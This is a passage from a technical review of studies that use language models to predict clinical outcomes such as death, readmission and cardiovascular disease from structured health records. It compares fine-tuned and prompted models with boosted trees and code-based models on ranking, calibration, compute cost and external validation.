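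The language models had a higher net benefit than the conventional models, but the comparison was uneven. The researchers corrected only the language models, and they trained logistic regression, random forest and LightGBM with the same equal weighting of outcomes that distorted the risks from Yang and colleagues' logistic regression. They acknowledge that recalibration might have improved the conventional models too. Both researchers own shares in TinyPred, a company that develops predictive models, and the study had no outside funding. That is a reason to want an independent replication, particularly of the net benefit results. The AUROC results are harder to dismiss because they hold for two language models, five competitors and three datasets.

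### Models pretrained on tables

Tabular foundation models look like the natural competitor when labels are scarce, because they too predict from labelled examples. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) describes how TabPFN does this. It receives the labelled rows and the new row together and returns a prediction in one pass. Its training teaches it to approximate this average:

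P(y | x, D) = ∫ P(y | x, θ) P(θ | D) dθ

D is the set of labelled patients, x is the new patient, and θ is one possible rule for predicting the outcome from a patient's values. The formula averages the predictions of all the rules, giving more weight to those that fit the labelled patients better. With ten patients, many rules fit almost equally well, so the average is not very informative. It becomes more precise as more labelled patients are added and fewer rules fit them well.

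TabPFN has learned from artificial tables how columns tend to relate to each other, but it has not learned what a clinical variable such as lactate means. *Closing the Context Gap* (2026) reports that such models often match or beat boosted trees, but that their performance depends heavily on the number of examples. That fits Bigan and Dufour's results, in which TabPFN's ROC curves varied widely between sets of ten patients.

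A language model has roughly the opposite strengths. In Garnelo and Czarnecki's tests, Claude learned poorly from labelled rows with unnamed columns, especially when there were many rows. In Bigan and Dufour's test without context, the language models only tied with the conventional ones. The two results are compatible, because the conventional models hadn't learned much from 10 or 20 patients either. A hospital with hundreds of labelled patients has little reason to put them all in a prompt, because TabPFN or a boosted tree can use them better.

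### Combining medical knowledge with local data

A hospital can combine its own data with a language model's knowledge. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Integrate Clinical Knowledge and Machine Learning Predictions*, did this for 767 patients who had lung cancer surgery in Beijing, to predict whether the cancer had reached lymph nodes in the middle of the chest. It had in 104 patients (13.6%).

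The researchers first trained four conventional models, including a random forest. They then gave a language model the patient's data, a conventional model's predicted risk and the share of patients with affected nodes. They prompted it to estimate the risk from the patient's data alone, and then to revise that estimate using the other two numbers. They ran each prompt five times and combined the answers.

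| | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.752 | 0.402 |
| GPT-5.4 nano alone | 0.749 | 0.335 |
| Four conventional models combined | 0.767 | 0.386 |
| GPT-5.4 nano with the random forest's risk | 0.781 | 0.415 |

The AUROC is 0.029 higher than the random forest's (P = 0.003). The gain in average precision, a measure of the area under the precision-recall curve, could easily be chance (P = 0.53). Yu and colleagues tried 48 combinations of language model, conventional model and way of merging the five answers, and these figures are for one of the best. Multiplying the AUROC P value by 48, a strict correction for so many attempts, gives 0.14. But the AUROC rose in 47 of the 48 combinations. These results are not independent, because they all use the same patients, but their consistent direction makes a small real gain plausible. Combining the random forest with the larger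 GPT-5.4 worked no better than combining it with GPT-5.4 nano.

The source of the gain is less clear. The language model received each patient's full disease history and scan report, while the conventional models received only 26 variables, some of them extracted from those reports. The extra text could account for the improvement. The comparison with four combined conventional models also left out the language model's own risk estimate, so it can't show whether a simple formula could combine that estimate with the others as well as the language model does. Each conventional model was trained on about 690 patients, so this also isn't a test with scarce labels.

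Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the performance of radiomics, nomograms, machine learning, and large language models*, used such a formula for 599 patients with severe pneumonia at two Chinese hospitals, about 30% of whom died within 28 days:

final risk = G × (risk from local data) + (1 − G) × (language model's risk)

A small neural network sets the weight G, between 0 and 1, for each patient. Because G varies, this formula can change how patients rank by risk, which recalibration can't do. Lin and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.78 for ChatGPT and 0.90 for XGBoost, but don't make clear whether the 0.78 is for ChatGPT alone or for the combined system. If it is for the combined system, the network set the weights badly, since a G of 1 would have ignored ChatGPT. The test set had only 120 patients.

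A simpler design would add the language model's log-odds as one more column in a logistic regression:

logit(p) = b₀ + b_LM × logit(p_LM) + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

With no other columns, this is Platt scaling. A hospital could start there and add its own variables as it collects more labelled patients. The weight b_LM would then show how much the language model still contributes. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues tested this version.

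## Fine-tuning on structured records

A hospital with thousands of labelled patients can fine-tune a language model rather than only correct its output. Small open-weight models rank patients poorly without fine-tuning, but after it they perform nearly as well as conventional models trained on the same patients, and sometimes better. Fine-tuning can also produce well-calibrated risks, as long as the training data keep the true share of patients with the outcome.

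### What the training changes

Each training example pairs a patient's record, written as text, with the outcome. In *Adaptable Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction from Heterogeneous Data using Large Language Models*, Lübeck, Wildberger and colleagues (2025) wrote each person's data as a list of variable names and values, followed by a question about whether the person would have a major cardiovascular event within ten years. The example ended with the correct answer, "Yes" or "No".

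The model computes the token probability of "Yes", p, and the training program scores it by log loss, with the outcome y coded 1 or 0:

Loss = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

If a model predicts a 29% risk of death for the woman with pneumonia, the loss is 1.24 if she dies and 0.34 if she survives. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss and moves on to the next patients.

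This loss encourages calibration because, among patients whose true risk is q, its average is lowest when p equals q. In the training examples, "Yes" follows a record as often as such patients have the outcome, so the token probability becomes an estimate of risk. This guarantee applies only to the training patients. A model trained on the same patients many times can memorise their outcomes, and its predicted risks for new patients then become too extreme.

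Some researchers replace the answer word with a classification head, a small added layer that outputs a probability. Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026), in *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, put a special marker at the end of each record and took the list of numbers, h, that the network computes at that position:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

This is a logistic regression on inputs that the language model computes, and fine-tuning adjusts those inputs along with the weights w and the constant b.

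LoRA saves memory by adding the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to each frozen weight matrix W₀ and training only those two:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r is small, and α is a fixed scaling constant. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, but with a rank of 16 only 131,072 numbers need training. Lübeck and colleagues used that rank on some of the matrices in Mistral-7B, an open-weight model, and the number of parameters they trained was about 0.13% of the model's weight count. QLoRA saves more memory by storing the frozen weights at lower precision.

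### How balancing the data distorts the risks

When only 2.6% of patients die, most small batches of training examples contain no deaths, and a model can reach a low loss by giving everyone a low risk. Researchers often respond by duplicating the records of patients who died, dropping some of the survivors, or giving each death more weight in the loss. All three methods make death appear more common than it is, and the model learns this inflated rate.

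If each death counts w times as much as a survivor, the loss is lowest when the predicted odds are w times the true odds:

logit(p) = logit(q) + ln(w)

Giving the two groups equal total weight at a prevalence of 2.6% requires w = 0.974/0.026, or about 37.5. A model that fits such data perfectly would give these risks:

| True risk | Predicted risk after balancing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 27% |
| 2.6% | 50% |
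| 10% | 81% |
| 30% | 94% |

This problem, like any wrong prevalence, does not show up in the AUROC. Balancing had the same effect on the logistic regression that Yang and colleagues trained on students' questionnaires. If the model fits the weighted data well, subtracting ln(w), here 3.62, from every patient's log-odds removes the distortion. Otherwise the hospital has to recalibrate the model on patients in their natural proportions.

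### Covid-19 deaths at four hospitals

In a much-cited Scientific Reports paper, *Large Language Models versus Classical Machine Learning*, Ghaffarzadeh-Esfahani and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with conventional models using F1 scores, which don't measure ranking or calibration. They predicted death from the records of 9,134 covid-19 patients from four hospitals, converting each patient's row into text for the language models.

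Without fine-tuning, GPT-4 had the best F1 of the language models, 0.43, and Mistral-7B identified 1% of deaths. Fine-tuning Mistral-7B with QLoRA raised its recall to 79%. Its F1 in external validation was then 0.74, compared with 0.83 for the best conventional model. In internal validation, XGBoost had an F1 of 0.87.

A recall of 79% and an F1 of 0.74 imply a precision of about 70%. For every 100 patients who died, the model flagged 79, and it also flagged about 34 patients who survived.

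Part of the rise in recall from 1% to 79% may come from a better cut-off rather than from anything the model learned about covid-19. Before fine-tuning, Mistral-7B may already have ranked patients moderately well, as Meditron-7B did in ClinicalBench. Comparing AUROC before and after fine-tuning would separate these two effects.

F1 is also hard to interpret without the prevalence π, because flagging every patient gives an F1 of 2π/(1 + π). If 27% of the test patients died, flagging everyone would match GPT-4's 0.43. It would match fine-tuned Mistral's 0.74 only if 59% died, so fine-tuned Mistral very probably distinguished between patients.

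### A tie with boosted trees in UK Biobank

Lübeck and colleagues' study is a cleaner comparison because their language model and the conventional models received the same 12 variables, which were standard risk factors such as age, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol. The study included 467,063 UK Biobank participants without cardiovascular disease, of whom 7.5% developed it within ten years. It used about 350,000 of them for training and 93,000 for testing.

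| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned (AdaCVD) | 0.738 |
| LightGBM | 0.738 |
| PREVENT, a recent American risk score | 0.727 |
| QRISK, a British risk score | 0.688 |
| Untrained language model | 0.616 |

According to its abstract, AdaCVD surpasses standard machine learning approaches, but it only tied with boosted trees. The comparison with QRISK is also a little unfair to QRISK, which uses a measure of neighbourhood deprivation that was unavailable, so everyone was given the median value.

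The untrained models were small, with 2 to 8 billion weights, and some never answered in the requested format. A larger untrained model might have come much closer to AdaCVD. The formula that Han and colleagues derived from GPT-4's answers had a concordance index of 0.736 among UK Biobank participants, although they used a narrower definition of cardiovascular events. For these familiar risk factors, fine-tuning may therefore add little to how well a large model already ranks people by risk. It helped more clearly with calibration. GPT-4's formula predicted an average risk about twice the actual rate, whereas AdaCVD's predicted risks closely matched the observed ones across the risk groups.

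AdaCVD's AUROC rose to 0.774 when it was also given the rest of the UK Biobank data, including blood tests, past diagnoses, lifestyle and genetic risk scores. Medical history contributed the most. The published comparison with LightGBM covers only the 12 basic factors, so the gain may come from the extra data, and tree-based models might improve as much with it.

The researchers also argue that a language model handles incomplete records better. The version trained on complete records did noticeably worse when some information was missing, but further training on random subsets of each person's data fixed most of this. One model can then be used for many kinds of record. This isn't unique to language models, since LightGBM also accepts missing values and could be trained on random subsets in the same way.

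A language model has an advantage when the same information is written as prose. Lübeck and colleagues had a language model rewrite participants' data as short clinical notes. AdaCVD, trained only on lists, had an AUROC of 0.685 on these notes, and 0.697 after further training on ten of them. A model trained on notes from the start needed more than 1,000 notes to do as well. *From Structured Data to Clinical Notes* (2025), a conference abstract on UK Biobank data, reports the same kind of transfer. Real clinical notes are messier than notes a model generates from structured fields.

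The final experiment used 3,014 people from the Framingham Heart Study, an American study that began in 1948. Without further training, AdaCVD had an AUROC of 0.687 there. Training on half of the participants, about 1,500 people, raised it to about 0.693, the same as the Framingham risk score's. The same training raised the AUROC of Mistral-7B without the UK Biobank training only from 0.614 to 0.625. Most of AdaCVD's performance in Framingham came from the UK Biobank training. The Framingham results include only AUROCs, so they don't show whether AdaCVD's predicted risks were still calibrated in a population with different risk factors and event rates.

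### Words, codes and numbers

Gupta and colleagues' system, tEHR, outperformed conventional models, with the highest AUROC on all four outcomes they tested in MIMIC-IV. They changed its inputs one at a time to find out why.

The system turns each event in a patient's record into a phrase that includes the time since the previous event and any measured value, rounded to one decimal place. Mistral-7B first learns to predict the next token in the records of about 292,000 patients, without any outcome labels. It then learns to predict one outcome at a time, with a classification head. At admission to intensive care, the model predicts death in the unit; at hospital admission, it predicts death in hospital; and at discharge, it predicts readmission.

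The table gives AUROCs for three of the outcomes.

| | Death in intensive care | Death in hospital | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.887 | 0.932 | 0.775 |
| Without the first stage | 0.843 | 0.900 | 0.768 |
| Without measured values | 0.851 | 0.913 | 0.752 |
| Descriptions replaced by meaningless identifiers | 0.766 | 0.873 | 0.736 |
| Descriptions replaced by one new token per code | 0.772 | 0.871 | 0.766 |
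| XGBoost | 0.817 | 0.868 | 0.742 |
| Untrained Mistral-7B | 0.559 | 0.627 | 0.528 |

Without fine-tuning, Mistral-7B had an AUROC between 0.528 and 0.627 across all four outcomes, including readmission to intensive care. It is an older, small model, and these results understate what models can do without fine-tuning. In Lee and colleagues' test, Qwen3.5-9B reached 0.899 for death in hospital, though it had one more day of data on each patient.

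The most informative experiment replaced the description of each diagnosis, drug or test with a code, which the model read as a new token with no prior meaning. The network and the two training stages stayed the same. The AUROC for death in intensive care fell from 0.887 to 0.772. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model's performance depends partly on its knowledge of medical words, not only on the size of the network.

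Other results support that conclusion. Swapping the descriptions among a patient's events lowered the AUROC to 0.791, even though the text still contained plausible medical terms, now attached to the wrong events. Replacing the descriptions with meaningless identifiers, as in the table, keeps each event's identity, so it would have reduced performance much less if the model had relied only on local statistics.

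But the drop probably exaggerates the value of the words. A much smaller Transformer, the type of network behind language models, reached 0.866 when the researchers trained it from scratch on the codes. Mistral-7B did far worse with them, so part of its loss must come from fitting thousands of new tokens into a network built for text. The version with codes also had only 5 hours of first-stage training on a graphics processor (GPU), compared with 85 for the full system, partly because its records were shorter. For readmission within 30 days, using codes lowered the score by only 0.009.

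Measured values mattered on every outcome, while removing the written time intervals made almost no difference. The values also complicate the comparison with XGBoost, which received only counts of how often each code occurred, so it had the number of lactate measurements but not their results. The fairer comparison is with tEHR without values, which leads XGBoost by 0.034 for death in intensive care, 0.045 for death in hospital and 0.010 for readmission. The study didn't include an XGBoost model with the latest laboratory results, which might have closed some or all of the remaining gap to the full system.

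The researchers also fine-tuned Mistral-7B to generate the answer as a token, without a classification head or the first stage. It scored 0.811 for death in intensive care and 0.786 for death in hospital, compared with 0.843 and 0.900 for the version with a head. Generating the answer as a token isn't always a disadvantage, since AdaCVD did so and tied with LightGBM, though it had far more training examples and much shorter inputs.

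### Language models against models of medical codes

An EHR foundation model is a natural comparison for a fine-tuned language model because it has already learned from millions of patient records. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, the fine-tuned language model tEHR outperformed CLMBR-T, an EHR foundation model pretrained on Stanford patients, even after they fine-tuned CLMBR-T too. The AUROCs for death in intensive care were 0.887 for tEHR and 0.861 for CLMBR-T.

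*Disease Risk Prediction Using Structured EHR Data*, a preprint from April 2026, compared fine-tuned Mistral and Llama models with CLMBR and Med-BERT, which are pretrained on medical codes. The tasks were predicting heart failure in people with diabetes and predicting a pancreatic cancer diagnosis. On datasets with more than 30,000 patients, the models pretrained on medical codes had a higher AUROC, by less than one percentage point.

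These results are compatible because a model of medical codes works best on data that use its own codes. CLMBR-T reads only codes from a fixed vocabulary, and Gupta and colleagues could translate just 79.4% of the events in the Boston records into it. CLMBR-T was also limited to 496 events, while tEHR could use up to 2,048. A language model doesn't need the translation because it can read the description in words that comes with almost every code. Gupta and colleagues could therefore run tEHR on British general practice records with more than 241,000 distinct codes, for which they found no mapping to CLMBR-T's vocabulary.

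The preprint's smallest dataset shows why AUROC alone is not enough to choose between these models. It had 3,810 patients, 199 of them with pancreatic cancer.

| | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, fine-tuned | 0.861 | 0.411 |
| Med-BERT, fine-tuned | 0.853 | 0.559 |

The difference in AUROC could be due to chance (P = 0.27), but the difference in AUPRC probably isn't (P = 0.001). Med-BERT ranked more of the true cases near the top, which matters for a rare cancer because a hospital might be able to scan only the few patients with the highest risk. The best results in the same preprint came from language models that hadn't been fine-tuned, with their internal representations of each record used as inputs to a simple classifier.

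### Training on very few examples

Some gains from fine-tuning come from learning how to answer. *EHRStruct* fine-tuned Qwen-7B with LoRA on 30 examples per task, across 11 tasks ranging from looking up values to predicting death. Performance rose substantially, and training on all the tasks together worked better than training on each separately.

Before training, Qwen-7B had produced no valid output for predicting death on the benchmark's artificial patients. Thirty examples are enough to teach a model to answer "yes" or "no", but hardly enough for it to learn which patients die. The researchers held back a tenth of the examples and made three passes through the rest in batches of eight, or about 12 weight updates per task. Joint training had roughly ten times as many. The researchers attribute the advantage of joint training to reasoning patterns that the tasks share, but the larger number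 of updates could also explain it.

The benchmark calculates its "AUC" for these tasks from yes-or-no answers, as the average of sensitivity and specificity, so it can rise when a model's cut-off improves even if its ranking of patients by risk doesn't. Gemini 2.5 was the best model without fine-tuning at predicting death in the synthetic patients, but it scored only 58.7% on this measure, where guessing gives 50%.

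Shin, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting and Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Parkinson Disease Diagnosis*, also found that smaller models needed fine-tuning to give stable results. In what they describe as an exploratory benchmark, models had to distinguish people with Parkinson's disease from healthy volunteers using ten variables, such as a score for movement problems and measurements from a brain scan. Doctors use similar information to make the diagnosis, so the task was easy for every kind of model.

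Logistic regression classified 119 of the 122 test participants correctly. The best language models with examples in the prompt classified 121 correctly, and GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on the study's training data, matched their F1 score. A difference of two people is too small to rank the methods. The researchers also chose the best prompt for each model using these same 122 people, which favours the prompted models.

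They then tested the models on 31 people who had joined the project later. The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini made no errors, one of the best results from prompting corresponds to one error, and logistic regression made three. With only 31 people, the fine-tuned model's true error rate could be as high as 11%. The models returned diagnoses rather than probabilities, so the study can't assess calibration.

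### Calibration after fine-tuning

None of these studies measured the same language model's calibration before and after fine-tuning, so the size of any improvement is uncertain. The fine-tuned models can still be compared with what a well-calibrated model should achieve. Gupta and colleagues report Brier scores and calibration slopes for patients who were not in the training data. The table also includes the Brier score of a constant forecast, which assigns every patient the same risk, calculated from the published prevalence.

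| | Death in intensive care | Readmission to intensive care | Death in hospital | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier: constant forecast | 0.071 | 0.123 | 0.028 | 0.167 |
| Brier: tEHR | 0.055 | 0.091 | 0.022 | 0.131 |
| Brier: XGBoost | 0.061 | 0.106 | 0.024 | 0.142 |
| Brier: CLMBR-T, fine-tuned | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.024 | 0.181 |
| Slope: tEHR | 0.90 | 1.01 | 0.85 | 1.03 |
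| Slope: XGBoost | 1.12 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.16 |
| Slope: CLMBR-T, fine-tuned | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

tEHR was almost perfectly calibrated for the two kinds of readmission, with ECEs of 0.006 and 0.005, whereas untrained models often have an ECE above 0.2. tEHR's predicted risks of death were somewhat too extreme. For death in hospital, XGBoost and a code-based Transformer initialized with a language model's representations of the codes had better calibration slopes than tEHR (1.01 for the Transformer). tEHR's Brier scores were lower partly because it ranked patients better.

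Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee calibration, as CLMBR-T's results show. The model ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.762 for 30-day readmission, but its Brier score for that outcome was worse than that of a forecast giving every patient the same risk. Its calibration slopes were far below 1, which suggests overfitting. A hospital should therefore check a fine-tuned model on patients held out of the training data, just as it would check a model that hasn't been fine-tuned.

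Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, tried to build calibration into the training. They used free-text discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, but the method would also work with structured records. They first fine-tuned small medical language models in the ordinary way, then trained new classification heads with two extra terms in the loss. One term penalises confident errors, and the other pulls each patient's predicted risk towards the outcome rate among the 100 or 200 most similar records in the training data.

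The extra terms lowered the Brier score on every outcome. The table shows the results for BioGPT, one of the three models, with the constant forecast again calculated from the prevalence.

| Outcome | Prevalence | Constant forecast | Ordinary loss | CURA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days of discharge | 0.88% | 0.009 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
| Death within 30 days of discharge | 2.87% | 0.028 | 0.064 | 0.038 |
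| Death in hospital | 1.71% | 0.017 | 0.044 | 0.029 |
| Over a day in intensive care | 2.50% | 0.024 | 0.105 | 0.085 |
| Discharge within 12 hours | 0.74% | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.010 |

All ten trained models in the table did worse than giving every patient the average risk. Poor ranking doesn't explain this, at least for deaths after discharge, where CURA's AUROC was about 0.89. The likely cause is the "ordinary" loss, which gives extra weight to the rarer outcome and so raises the predicted risks. CURA keeps that weighting and corrects only part of the resulting error. Training without the weights, or subtracting the constant they add to the log-odds, would have been a simpler comparison.

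The researchers also report that CURA usually reduced "false reassurance", the share of patients with the outcome to whom a model confidently gave a low risk. They count a prediction as confidently low if the predicted risk is below 10% and the uncertainty score is below 0.1. The score is calculated from the predicted risk, and for low risks it falls below 0.1 only when the risk is under about 1.3%. The average risk of death within seven days is 0.88%, so a perfectly calibrated model would put many patients under that limit, and the few who died would count as false reassurance. A model that gave everyone a 5% risk would have no false reassurance. A lower rate can therefore result from overestimated risks as well as from better predictions.

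### The cost in labels and computing

The language models that matched or beat boosted trees were trained on many labels. AdaCVD's training data included roughly 26,000 people who developed cardiovascular disease, and tEHR learned to predict death in intensive care from 75,050 stays with 5,881 deaths. A hospital with that much data can also train a good conventional model. The evidence is mixed for smaller numbers of labels. *TabLLM* did better than boosted trees when trained on a handful of labelled rows, but Mistral-7B learned little from 1,500 people in the Framingham data.

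Fine-tuning also takes far more computing. Gupta and colleagues measured the cost on one Nvidia H200, a high-end data-centre GPU.

| | GPU-hours, first stage | GPU-hours, death in intensive care | Time per prediction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | none | none | 0.21 ms | 0.817 |
| Transformer trained on codes | 96 | 16 | 8.8 ms | 0.866 |
| tEHR with Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | 7 | 68 ms | 0.822 |
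| tEHR with Mistral-7B | 85 | 26 | 301 ms | 0.887 |

Only the second stage has to be repeated for each new outcome. Much of the computation comes from writing records as text, which takes about seven tokens for a typical event instead of one. Using a smaller language model cuts the training time by three quarters, but it also removes nearly all of the advantage over XGBoost in predicting death in intensive care.

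tEHR with Mistral-7B takes a third of a second per prediction, which is fast enough when a doctor asks about one patient but adds up when a hospital updates the risk of every inpatient each time a laboratory result arrives. Making 100,000 predictions one at a time would take tEHR more than eight hours on the H200 and XGBoost 21 seconds.

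## Tests at other hospitals and in other countries

A hospital with too few patients or too little computing power for fine-tuning could use a model fine-tuned at another hospital, or one that has not been fine-tuned. In both cases, the published AUROC was measured on patients from elsewhere. Researchers have tested several systems built around language models in new hospitals and countries, and most of the systems still ranked patients reasonably well. The researchers measured calibration less often, although conventional models tend to lose calibration when used in new settings.

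### External validation without a home hospital

Fadlon, Dov and colleagues (2025), in *Decode Like a Clinician*, used Me-LLaMA-13B, a medical language model, to predict complications in patients with hip fractures. Its AUROC was 0.583 at a hospital in Tel Aviv and 0.594 at Sheba Medical Center, also in Israel. The model wasn't trained on labels from either hospital, so its AUROC couldn't drop between a training hospital and a new one, but it was low at both.

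People still make choices around an untrained model, usually with one set of patients in front of them:

- They keep the prompt that scores best. In *ClinicRealm*, a longer prompt with an invented example patient gave GPT-4o its best AUROC for mortality on the Boston data but lowered it on the Wuhan data.
- They may put labelled patients in the prompt, and the share of those patients who died can influence the predictions.
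- They set a threshold above which a patient counts as high-risk.
- They fit recalibration constants to local outcomes.

Recalibration constants are especially likely to be wrong at another hospital. For example, the constant of −2.83 that lowers MedJev's predicted risks suits a death rate of 2.6%. Suppose another hospital uses it on a ward where 10% of patients die, and only the death rate differs. The right constant there is about −1.4, so the corrected odds would be about a quarter of the correct value. A patient with a true risk of 30% would get a corrected risk of 9%.

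In a fair external test of a zero-shot model, researchers fix the prompt, the model version, the threshold and any correction before anyone looks at outcomes in the second hospital. If they tune any of these on the new patients, they are instead answering the easier question of whether the method can be adapted.

### What changes from one hospital to the next

A drop in performance can have several causes, and they call for different repairs.

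| What changes | Example | Usual effect on a model that moves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Patient mix | The second hospital admits younger and less severely ill patients | Predicted risks fall along with actual risks, so calibration can survive. The AUROC may fall because the patients are more alike |
| Prevalence, beyond what the patient mix explains | More patients die at the same recorded values, perhaps because they arrive later | All log-odds are off by roughly the same constant, and the AUROC barely changes |
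| Coding and measurement | The second hospital records fewer chronic diseases, or its laboratory uses other units | The weights no longer fit the values, so both ranking and calibration can suffer |

Language models have a plausible advantage only in the last row. A logistic regression can't detect that creatinine is reported in µmol/L instead of mg/dL, but a language model can read the unit. It can also read "heart failure" whatever code a country uses for it. Neither ability provides information about the death rate on the new ward.

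Coded records also differ in how much of a patient's history they contain. *Cross-biobank generalizability and accuracy of electronic health record-based predictors* compares conventional risk scores for 13 diseases in British, Estonian and Finnish data. Scores trained in Britain and Estonia remained predictive in the other countries' data, but scores for asthma, gout and knee arthritis predicted less well in UK Biobank. The researchers suggest this is because the Finnish registers go back further and the Estonian data include primary care, so both contain more of each person's diagnoses.

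### Two conventional models at a second site

Two recent studies of ordinary logistic regressions give a standard of comparison. Liu, Fan and Zou (2026), in *A Machine Learning Model for Predicting 28‐Day Mortality*, studied intensive care patients with a stroke and signs of inflammation throughout the body. They trained their model on the Boston data in MIMIC-IV and tested it on eICU, which covers other American hospitals. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of a nomogram for early prediction*, predicted liver injury in patients with sepsis. They trained their model at two hospitals in Hebei, China, and tested it in Chongqing.

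In the table, "home" means patients from the original hospitals whom the researchers left out of training. The scaled Brier scores are calculated from the published Brier scores and prevalences.

| | Stroke deaths, home | Stroke deaths, eICU | Liver injury, home | Liver injury, Chongqing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 485 | 818 | 339 | 424 |
| Prevalence | 25.2% | 17.4% | 41.6% | 43.2% |
| AUROC | 0.846 | 0.794 | 0.918 | 0.884 |
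| Calibration intercept | 0.020 | 0.088 | 0.025 | 0.945 |
| Calibration slope | 1.102 | 0.828 | 0.643 | 0.600 |
| Brier score | 0.135 | 0.123 | 0.110 | 0.140 |
| Scaled Brier score | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.43 |

By the usual standards, the stroke model was well calibrated in the eICU data, with a calibration intercept near 0 and a slope of 0.83. Its Brier score improved, but only because fewer patients died in that dataset. The scaled Brier score, which adjusts for the death rate and is better when higher, fell by half.

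The intercept of 0.088 may also be less reassuring than it looks. Its 95% confidence interval (−0.247 to 0.422) is too wide for an intercept fitted on its own with 142 deaths, so Liu and colleagues probably fitted it together with the slope. If so, the intercept has to be interpreted with the slope, and a predicted risk of 10% corresponds to an actual risk of about 15%, and a predicted 20% to about 26%. The model would then underestimate the risk of most patients, even though mortality was lower in eICU than in Boston.

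Coding could have contributed to such an error. One of the model's nine inputs is the Charlson index, which assigns points for chronic diseases. The eICU patients had lower scores, and the researchers suspect that this partly reflects how the hospitals recorded diagnoses. Each point adds 0.081 to the log-odds. If a hospital's records omit diagnoses worth three points, the model predicts a risk of 16% for a patient whose predicted risk should be 20%.

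The liver model, by contrast, already had a slope of only 0.643 in held-out patients from the original hospitals, so most of the error in its slope was there before the model was tested in Chongqing. The likely cause is overfitting, because Tan and colleagues had chosen five variables from 71 candidates using 211 patients with liver injury. In Chongqing, the intercept changed to 0.945, which means the actual odds were about 2.6 times the predicted odds.

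Differences in measurement might explain this. The hospitals used their own laboratory equipment, and the model gives great weight to the INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots. INR readings 0.23 lower in Chongqing would be enough to shift the log-odds by 0.945. A difference between the patients that the five variables don't capture could produce the same shift. Prevalence can't explain it, since it was nearly the same in both places.

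At the fixed threshold of 49.8%, the error caused the model to miss more patients in Chongqing than expected. It missed 67 of the 183 who developed liver injury, compared with about 45 expected from its sensitivity in the held-out Hebei patients. Both models performed respectably by published standards, but both would need recalibration before a hospital relied on their risk percentages.

### Language models as encoders of records

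A language model can also help with the move to another hospital or country without making the prediction itself. In *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders*, the researchers wrote each patient's record as a list of descriptions, such as the names of diagnoses and drugs, and kept only the latest entry for each code. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an open-weight model, converted each list into 4,096 numbers. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression on labelled patients to predict an outcome from those numbers.

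The researchers tested this on EHRSHOT's 15 tasks and then on 387,464 people in UK Biobank, where the tasks were to predict death, hospitalisation and the onset of 23 diseases within a year. The main comparison model was CLMBR-T-base, which was trained on the codes of Stanford patients. CLMBR had an advantage on EHRSHOT, which comes from the same hospital system, but a serious disadvantage on UK Biobank, because the researchers could translate only 7,969 of the 50,702 codes there (16%) into its vocabulary. The translated codes covered a quarter of the recorded events.

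The table shows AUROCs averaged over groups of tasks.

| | EHRSHOT | UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as encoder | 0.769 | 0.751 |
| The same, with only the codes that CLMBR can read | not tested | 0.743 |
| CLMBR-T-base | 0.769 | 0.736 |
| Counts of codes with boosted trees | 0.777 | 0.708 |

CLMBR did surprisingly well given that it could read only 16% of the codes in the British records. The language model was significantly better on 6 of the 25 British tasks and worse on none. When the researchers restricted it to the same codes CLMBR could read, its lead shrank by about half, and it was significantly better on only two tasks. So about half of its small lead came from reading more of the record, and the rest came from some other difference between the models.

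The comparison with boosted trees is less clear. The trees were best at predicting hospitalisation in UK Biobank, with an AUROC of 0.709 against 0.698 for the language model, but they did much worse at predicting new diagnoses, with 0.634 against 0.743. The researchers' explanation is that boosted trees are hard to train when very few people develop a disease. A simpler conventional model might have come closer to the language model on new diagnoses.

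The language model did slightly better than CLMBR when there were few labels. Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2026) revised the counts for EHRSHOT in *Author Correction*. With eight positive and eight negative training examples per task, the language model was significantly better on four tasks and worse on one. With 64 of each, it was better on three and worse on two.

The researchers reused the method of turning records into numbers in a second country, but they trained a new logistic regression on British labels for every task, so this isn't external validation in the usual sense. The results show that a hospital can use the encoder without translating its codes, but not how a predictor trained at Stanford would perform in Britain. The researchers measured performance with AUROC, AUPRC and the Brier score, so the direction of any calibration error remains unknown.

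The language model is more convenient but much slower than CLMBR. On eight H200 graphics processors, it took almost 22 hours to encode the whole of EHRSHOT, while CLMBR took about six minutes. Part of the difference comes from giving the language model a separate instruction for each task, which meant encoding 1.16 million texts instead of about 406,000.

The researchers also asked a related model, Qwen3-8B, to answer "Yes" or "No" directly. On EHRSHOT its average AUROC was 0.611 without examples and 0.636 with two. Fine-tuning it on 128 positive and 128 negative examples per task raised this to 0.719, slightly below the 0.733 of a logistic regression trained on the encoder's output with the same number of examples. A hospital that has a few hundred labels may therefore get better predictions by using a language model to encode the records and a logistic regression to predict the outcome.

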